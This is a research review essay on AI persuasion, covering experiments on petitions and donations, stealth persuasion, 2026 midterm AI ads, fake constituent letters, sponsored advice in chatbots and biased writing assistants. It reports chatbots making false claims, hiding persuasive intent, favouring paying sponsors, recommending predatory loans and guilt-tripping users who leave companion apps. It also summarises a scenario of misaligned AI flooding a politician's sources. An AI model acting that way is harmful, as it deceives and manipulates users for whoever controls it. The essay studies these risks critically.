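People can report a changed attitude on a survey without having to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking to a chatbot. Across two experiments, 14,779 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that either tried to persuade them to sign a real petition or discussed a neutral topic. The petitions covered issues such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. To sign,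 participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where conversations lasted about seven minutes. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

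The chatbots that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero. But with so few cases, and with all the strategies doing fairly well at getting signatures, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

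The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments increased it by 20.6. A chatbot free to mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted the effect on their attitudes but did not predict the effect on signing.

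Attitudes also changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Most of the effect on behavior therefore came from people deciding to act without changing their minds much. If a woman who has always cared about woodland signs a petition to protect trees after a chatbot prompts her, she is probably acting on her own values. The extra signatures are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot shifted anyone's influence to someone else's cause.

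The choice between charities is more troubling for the strategy-stealing assumption. In the first experiment, participants could send the money they had raised to a different charity, and those the chatbot had persuaded were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organization behind the petition. The chatbot had redirected some of their giving, perhaps without changing what they cared about, and a persuader can apparently do this just by reaching people first.

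In a separate experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so the right kind of information can evidently help change behavior too.

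These are real actions, but the stakes are low. People give away part of an unexpected pound much more readily than they sign over land, and no experiment of this kind has asked participants to risk their savings.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed some participants again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Among voters in the three-country study, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

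The contest with debaters and canvassers has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

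Most of the change disappears within a year, although a small part may last. The survival of any effect suggests that participants weren't only trying to please the researchers, since few people would keep that up for ten months. But the decline isn't very reassuring about decisions people can't reverse, such as signing over land. The studies also didn't test what happens when a chatbot returns to the subject every week, which might sustain the effect or just bore people.

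### Facts, false claims and manipulation

David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, said in an article on AIhub that chatbots persuade people by providing many factual claims for their side. He added that the claims may be false, and that even accurate ones can mislead by leaving things out. The prosecutor who chose which tests to run was selective in much the same way.

The evidence for this explanation is good but uneven. In the British experiments published in Science, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Slowing it down also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt by only about 7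 points.

Chen and colleagues found a different pattern. Telling the chatbot to rely on information seemed to make Claude slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5 moved only 11.0% of people with that instruction and 20.4% without it. Conversations with more sources and numbers weren't more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations were those in which the chatbot urged some action, such as phoning a politician, perhaps because chatbots suggest action once a person already seems to agree. Making many claims probably explains much of some models' effect on attitudes, but it explains very little of AI's effect on whether people sign petitions.

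Persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared the AI with professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer release of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination they could identify had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

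The falsehoods may not be what persuades people. A model that researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive than when it argued normally. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training a model on earlier conversations that had gone well provides better evidence, because it made the model about 5 points more accurate without making it less persuasive. A model can evidently be both accurate and persuasive, but someone who trains only for persuasion has no reason to ensure that it is accurate.

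In the contest with debaters, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. In the three-country election study, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in every country, even when instructed to be truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025).

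Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three possibilities: each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with ordinary reasoning, at least when the claims are true. The third exploits an unreliable shortcut, because an AI can produce a long list for nearly any position. Their data can't separate these explanations.

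False claims come closer to plain deception, although it is hard to say that a chatbot intends them. The petition experiments also came closer to manipulation, on the account that treats it as hidden influence, because researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. They also told some chatbots to arouse moral outrage or make people imagine regretting inaction. Those methods worked, but so did every other method the researchers tried. A persuader apparently doesn't need to manipulate people to get a signature, and wouldn't gain much by doing so.

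### Whether anyone's values changed

These experiments measured people's views on policies and candidates, or what they signed and donated, but not whether their values changed. Someone who becomes less supportive of raising the minimum wage may care about poor workers as much as before but now believe that raising it eliminates jobs. Their rating could fall by the same amount if they had instead stopped caring about those workers.

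There is some evidence that the attitude changes came mostly from changes in beliefs rather than values. Information had large effects on attitudes, and most of those effects faded, which seems more likely if people forgot statistics than if they had adopted new values. This evidence is only indirect, because values can also fade when nothing supports them.

In a proper test, researchers would first ask people what they want for its own sake, and ask again after many conversations with a chatbot over several months. They would then correct every false claim, present the best arguments for the other side, and check which changes remained. Such an experiment would be slow and expensive. It would also raise an ethical problem, because if the chatbot succeeded, the researchers would have changed what someone cares about and might not know how to change it back.

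## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Researchers can pay people to talk with a chatbot, but a campaign or company first has to get people to listen. Its success therefore depends heavily on reach, the share of the intended audience that receives and attends to a message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, where people must receive the message before they can accept it.

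A rough formula combines reach with the other things that matter:

effect on the population = (reach × effect on those reached × share that lasts) − opposing persuasion

A growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for talking to voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used AI this way, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but saw it as another way to make voters feel that his campaign was listening.

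Most people don't reply to these texts. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes the sender of 2.5 million of them, who reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or at most 1.2% of the texts sent. Convos, a firm that builds chatbots for campaigns, did about as well in a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

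Suppose that each conversation moves a voter by 10 points on a 100-point scale, about the average in the large British experiments, and that a third of the effect lasts, roughly as it did among American voters. With a reach of 1.2% and nobody arguing for the other side, the average effect per text is

0.012 × 10 × 1/3 = 0.04 points

A chatbot that moves the people who talk to it by 10 points would move the average across the whole voter list by 0.04 points.

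This is an illustration, because nobody measured whether these texts changed anyone's opinions. The people who answer a political text may already support the candidate, or they may be undecided and unusually easy to persuade. A firm may count two short messages as a conversation, whereas the British conversations lasted about nine minutes. Views of presidential candidates shifted by much less than 10 points in the American experiment. The calculation also leaves out everyone who read the text without answering, and the text may have annoyed some of them.

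The formula is more useful for showing what would make AI persuasion dangerous. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the average effect from 0.04 points to 0.08, while raising its reach from 1.2% to 50% would multiply the effect by about forty. A persuader therefore gains far more from controlling something people already use every day than from writing better arguments. Mass texting may lose reach as more campaigns take it up. Josh Justice, who runs a texting platform, told OPB that texting grew because landlines were dying out and people had become wary of answering the door.

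Reaching people also keeps the cost up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that it costs $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Saving between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much less than the near-zero cost of writing replies would suggest. If a text costs 3 cents to send and 1.2% of people answer, each conversation costs $2.50 in texts alone.

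### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A chatbot that people already use could slip arguments into their ordinary conversations without having to text strangers. This is called stealth persuasion, while overt persuasion takes place in a conversation plainly meant to persuade. The abstract of Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that compared the two.

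The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

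This is good evidence against the fear that a popular chatbot could quietly reverse its users' views on a political question within a couple of months. It is better evidence on that point than any survey experiment, because people used the chatbot for their own purposes and the persuasion had to fit into those conversations. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an overtly persuasive conversation.

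The effect may have been small because the topic rarely came up, so most people heard hardly any of the arguments. An average of 0.034 would result if about 9% of the group had received something as effective as the overt conversation and the rest had received nothing. Alternatively, the topic may have come up often, but each argument had almost no effect. If the topic rarely came up, a persuader could have the chatbot raise it, although users might then notice and stop trusting the chatbot. If the arguments had almost no effect, the problem would be much harder to overcome.

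The chatbot in the experiment also had a difficult task, because it had to argue against people's existing views on a policy. A company might instead want to influence users who have no view yet and keep asking for advice, for example about which savings account to open. The experiment was also short, at eight weeks, compared with the years someone might spend with a companion chatbot, and it measured attitudes to a policy rather than values.

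A shift of one percentage point can still matter. If a chatbot with 100 million users moved them by that much toward the answer its owner wanted, a million more of them would give that answer. But the owner would have to keep this secret from everyone who worked on the chatbot or tested it, and the effect might fade as soon as the chatbot stopped trying to persuade people.

The overt conversation is less reassuring because it moved people by 21 points even though they had been using a chatbot for weeks and presumably knew what talking to one was like. Anyone who can get people to agree to such a conversation can apparently still change many minds, at least for a while.

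### Campaigns without AI

The small effect of stealth persuasion is less surprising given how little human campaigners usually achieve. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact, such as a visit, phone call or leaflet, changes which candidate Americans vote for in general elections. The average effect was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

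They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find the voters who would care. Campaigning long before an election could also have an effect that showed up when researchers measured it straight away, but it faded before anyone voted.

The first exception could become more common with AI, because software could cheaply do the laborious work of identifying persuadable voters. But in the British experiments, chatbots were hardly more persuasive when they had information about the listener. Such information might be more useful for deciding whom to talk to than what to say.

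The average effect of zero also applies to general elections, where nearly everyone already knows which party they prefer. Campaigns have had more success in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. Someone deciding whether to sell a field has no party label to follow either, so general elections may make people look harder to persuade than they are in other parts of life.

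A larger experiment tested political advertising on social media with about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates, or whether they voted.

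Part of the explanation is that campaigns aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money, and weren't mainly trying to convert people. People who stopped seeing these advertisements also still saw election news and television commercials and heard their friends' opinions. The experiment shows that one more source of persuasion adds little when people already encounter many others, but not what would happen if a single persuader had nearly all of someone's attention.

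### The 2026 midterms

Many experts expected AI to affect elections well before there was much evidence that it did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of AI researchers in which 79% were worried about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The 2024 American election gave little support to these worries. Tuquero (2024) reports in *'Not the AI election'* that misinformation was common that year but relied mostly on old methods, such as false claims in text and real pictures taken out of context. The AI images that spread most widely supported stories people were already telling.

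In 2026, campaigns tried AI on a much larger scale. By the last weekend before the election, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The equivalent figure for 2024 was about $50,000. Much of the money seems to have come late, since Franz and Ridout (2026) had counted less than half as much by early October in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. They also noted that many of the advertisements didn't disclose the use of AI.

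*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The Democrats won easily. Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost in Michigan, had run an ad showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. Ken Paxton also lost in Texas, where his campaign had used AI to show James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

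Analysts doubted that the advertisements mattered, partly because voters were unhappy with the Republicans for reasons no advertisement could change. Many scenes were also too absurd to believe, which may have made the advertisements look manipulative. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that the advertisements that work are often true stories told by real people. A programmer in Dallas remembered seeing AI advertisements that seemed clearly fake, but couldn't recall anything in them.

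These explanations are plausible, but one election result can't test them, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. They might have lost by more. Nor does the match between the result and the polls show that the advertisements had no effect, since a voter persuaded in September would have reported the new preference to pollsters in October. The best reason to think the effect was small is still the earlier evidence that political advertising of any kind moves few votes in a general election.

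The $187 million also went mostly toward showing people short videos. AI made the videos cheaper and stranger, but it didn't talk with the viewers. The midterms are therefore fairly good evidence about using AI to produce advertisements, but much weaker evidence about AI conversations.

Foreign governments had trouble getting noticed. CNA reported that Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University said that most small operations fail to reach real people, although they can do better if an influencer or politician shares their material.

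Saifuddin was more worried about trust than votes. Once people know that AI can fake recordings, anyone can dismiss a genuine one as fake. This could especially hurt people without capable AI, because they have fewer ways to check what is real. It would make it harder for them to defend their own cause, even if it didn't move them toward anyone else's.

### Influence on lawmakers

A persuader can also influence a government without changing any voter's mind. Lawmakers guess what their constituents want partly from the letters they receive, and AI can write those letters.

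The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether lawmakers' offices would treat such letters as real. They sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,100 American state legislators, on subjects such as gun control and health care. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. The legislators answered about 17% of the human emails and 15% of the AI ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, and GPT-3 is very weak by the standards of 2026.

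The experiment didn't measure whether any legislator changed position, and an aide may have sent a standard reply without telling the legislator. But it does suggest that reach is much less of an obstacle with legislators than with voters. About 15% of the AI emails got an answer, compared with around 1% of the campaign texts, because answering constituents is part of an office's job. There are also only a few thousand state legislators in the country, so a persuader can spend far more on each of them than on each voter.

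This complicates the idea that people without capable AI are safe as long as they keep their votes and their values. Suppose a town of 50,000 opposes a new data center, and 200 residents write to their representative to object. A developer's software then sends 2,000 letters in favor, each in a different style and with a local-sounding name. The residents' values haven't changed, and they can still vote the representative out. But she may approve the data center because she believes most people want it, and by the next election the builders will have finished.

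*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a much more extreme scenario, in which an AI targets a politician's allies, constituents and social media as well as the politician, so that nearly everything the politician sees supports the same conclusion. The essay argues that people don't have a great record of resisting a belief when many people they trust hold it. That seems right, but the scenario requires an AI with influence over almost every source a politician uses. Sending fake letters to an office that doesn't check them is much easier and could work today.

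AI companies and their investors can also spend money to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes what it regards as excessive regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules.

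These funds don't have to persuade voters of anything about AI. A fund can attack a candidate over immigration without mentioning the candidate's AI bill. Legislators who have seen a colleague attacked may then avoid AI legislation without being attacked themselves. This is ordinary political spending, and it would work in much the same way if people wrote all the advertisements. It shows how those who own AI could protect their position without persuasive AI. A voter might still want strict rules for AI but never find a candidate willing to propose them.

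### Whether AI persuasion is absent, early or hidden

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. AI now out-persuades experts in text conversations, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, so its effects should be visible by now, but he says there is no evidence of them. His subtitle explains that AIs "can't make you listen". Simon agrees that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and thinks changing their mind is harder still.

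The evidence supports most of this for elections. The reply rates for campaign texts, the eight-week experiment and the failures of foreign operations all suggest that the main obstacle is getting people's attention. But Tadepalli's evidence is about large effects. Somebody would probably have noticed if AI had moved an election by several points, whereas a shift of a few tenths of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

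One reply is that campaigns haven't yet learned to use AI well. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* argued that no candidate had yet shown what AI could do for a campaign, as Barack Obama's campaign did with social media in 2008. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements to be as good as any others by 2028. Better advertisements probably won't change much, since good human-made ones have had so little effect. A change in where people get their information could matter more. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Some campaigns are learning how to shape what chatbots tell voters about their candidates, as Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports.

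AI persuasion could also be happening where nobody can see it. In the experiment described in the CITP Blog post, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and off in the last days before the midterms. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never said whom to vote for, and the slant came from what the answers emphasized. These results are preliminary, and AI models rated the answers.

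A user reading one answer could not have spotted a slant that small, so the audit supports the claim that influence can be hidden. But the slant favored what each person already believed, and there is no sign that anyone intended it. It might make people more partisan, but it wouldn't move their votes or money to someone else's cause. The eight-week experiment tested hidden persuasion directly and found that it achieved little. People who think hidden AI persuasion is already powerful need to explain why it would work better outside the experiment.

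Covert accounts on social media are another possibility. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 34 undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on Reddit over four months. The accounts posted in a forum where people invite strangers to change their minds, which largely solved the problem of finding an audience. Objections came only after the experiment had ended. AI accounts can therefore go unnoticed for months, and investigators who find few covert campaigns can't assume that few exist. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore made a similar point to CNA about the midterms, adding that targets of such campaigns often prefer not to say they were targeted.

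As with the returns to advertising, small effects are hard to detect even when nobody is hiding anything. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need almost nine million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.04 points. The firm in the texting example sent only 2.5 million texts, so it could not have learned from its own data whether its average effect was 0.04 points or zero.

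Restraint by AI companies may also partly explain the lack of visible AI persuasion in the elections. OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services in 2024, and several AI companies set up teams to watch for abuse in 2026. Saifuddin thought it was too early to say whether these safeguards had worked. If they did, the lack of visible persuasion depends on decisions that the companies could reverse.

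AI persuasion appears to have had only small effects on elections so far, but this does not mean its effects on savings and land will also be small. Millions of people vote in an election, so a persuader who changes a few hundred minds has usually wasted the money. Someone who wants property needs far fewer successes. Suppose a swindler sends the same 2.5 million texts, has 30,000 conversations, and persuades one person in 300 to sign over land worth $200,000. The 100 victims would be too few to show up in any survey of attitudes, but they would lose $20 million in total.

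## Assistants that serve someone else

People open a popular AI assistant themselves, explain what they need and often act on the reply, so its owner doesn't have to get them to respond, as a swindler who texts strangers does. For many of them, it is the only AI they have. It may help them with nearly everything, but its owner can also use it to advance the owner's interests.

An assistant has a conflict of interest when the best answer for the user isn't the best one for whoever controls the assistant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, use the example of a travel assistant whose owner earns an extra commission on the more expensive of two similar flights. A conflict can also arise without a commission. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a developer that profits when people keep chatting and also controls the assistant's training, persona and memory.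 The developer's interests conflict with the user's whenever the user would be better off doing something else. The paper counts this as a breach of loyalty even if it harms nobody.

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put a client's interests first. Assistants currently owe their users no such duty, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), so an assistant could favor an advertiser without the user knowing. Companies could easily arrange this through the system prompt, a set of instructions they already give their assistants and that users normally don't see. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), someone asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500, but the platform has told the agent to favor certain sellers even when they charge more.

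An ordinary advertisement has to interrupt people, and they usually know a seller paid for it. Someone who asks an assistant about savings may tell it their income, debts and fears, and then consider only the three funds it names. The eight-week experiment, in which stealth persuasion achieved little, didn't test advice on such personal decisions.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By October 21 it was expanding them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, so the people who see them are mostly those who can't or won't pay for a more expensive plan.

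ChatGPT's advertisements are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI said it would keep them away from health and politics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see an advertisement based on that question, their rough location and their device, as Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains. OpenAI says advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation in which they want to appear. Users can turn off personalization based on their other chats, but OpenAI will still match advertisements to the current one. Free users can avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day.

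OpenAI's stated principle is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". If it keeps to this, its ads are more like those beside search results than like biased advice. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). That is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because trust would also be unaffected if the answers favored advertisers and nobody noticed.

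The separation may become harder to maintain. OpenAI has started testing agents sponsored by businesses and says it is exploring "more native ways" for companies to interact with people in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). Annualized ad revenue had already reached $1 billion, so the company has a growing reason to please advertisers.

### Whether people notice sponsored advice

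The best experiment on this question is by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

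| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

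Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

Showing sponsored books first in a chat worked about as well as showing them first in a search engine. This condition most resembles ChatGPT's current advertisements, though it isn't identical to them. The large effect appeared only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, and the warning and labels didn't reliably reduce it. A company could switch from one kind of chatbot to the other by rewriting a few instructions.

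The chatbots rarely invented facts. They were more likely to succeed when they described the other books flatly or with caveats. The researchers didn't vary these methods separately, so the methods may not have caused the success. Still, a shopper would find it hard to notice that a chatbot had undersold a book they had never heard of.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues stress that people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and that the share keeping their books fell by only about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored. But in every group more than 60% took the dollar. Most people apparently cared very little about their choice, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily a chatbot could redirect a pension. Participants also never saw the books they might have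 preferred, which they would need to see to judge their choice properly.

An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put advertisements directly into a chatbot's answers. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realized these were ads. About half of those asked about the "sponsored" icon said they hadn't seen it.

Some models favor sponsors more often than others. Wu and colleagues told 23 models that they should prioritize sponsored flights, which cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, but framed this as a suggestion rather than a requirement. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newest models tested, all since replaced, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight less often to users who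 seemed poor (49%) than to users who seemed well off (64%), but GPT-5.1 also recommended predatory loans in 71% of the tests in which a lender was the sponsor. The customers were simulated, so the results show what the models would advise but not what people would buy.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can also influence people while helping them say what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected what they wrote, and their answers to a later survey also moved toward that side.

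*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments with 2,582 people, in which biased autocomplete suggestions had the same effect. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to a brief summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. If that is right, the shift is similar to the effect of a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot that openly argues. According to the same summary, people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias hardly helped.

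The researchers in these experiments chose the bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that nobody had asked for. They told nine models to improve or redraft human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions, mostly in the same directions. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*, the models moved texts toward gun control, feminism and legal marijuana, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

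An author might not notice a small shift in one post, and might even like the result. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what could happen if a whole social network used the same editor. In this model, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with the posts they read. Each person gives weight λ to their original view. The AI moves every post a fraction 1 − m of the way toward its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, then

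final shift in average opinion = [(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))] × average shift from a single edit

Suppose the average opinion starts at 50 on a scale of 100, and the AI moves each post a fifth of the way toward 75. A single round of editing shifts the average post by 5 points. The average opinion eventually shifts by about 8 points if people give their original view 30% weight, and by about 16 if they give it 10%. If people are very stubborn and give their original view much more weight, the shift is less than 5 points. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing their posts about abortion with AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single round of editing.

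The opinions in these simulations were artificial, and real people also hear from friends and newspapers whose words no AI has edited. But the model shows how assistants can affect people who never use one, because those people still read posts that other people's assistants have changed.

A platform can also change the direction of the bias. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks its Grok model for background. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature with 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported posts opposing abortion considerably more often than posts supporting abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the difference to a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives". The part they quote doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended the slant, but an owner who wanted one could evidently produce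 it by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

### Advice on voting

Before the November 2026 midterms, Yale researchers studied how about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini to learn about the election. All of them already used chatbots at least once a week. Most wanted basic information, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

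When people asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After people shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* also found that initial refusals didn't last. Four of the five chatbots tested produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, in some cases after the reporters claimed to be in a hurry.

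A recommendation based on a voter's own views may help them act on their values. Many people don't have time to read about every race, and a careful comparison could be better than guessing from a name. But the Yale researchers pointed out that a chatbot's questions affect what people reveal and therefore what it recommends. If a voter agrees with one candidate about rents and with the other about policing, a chatbot that asks only about policing can steer the vote without saying anything false.

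The study didn't establish whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased, or whether anyone followed them, so it doesn't show that chatbots moved votes toward their owners' interests. Some owners do have such interests, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing political groups concerned with AI policy. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of American adults said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote.

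### Companion chatbots and goodbyes

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so they usually gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, chatting briefly and then saying it was leaving.

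Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to goodbyes used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others implied that the companion would suffer or pretended to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never did this, so companies can evidently build companions that let users leave.

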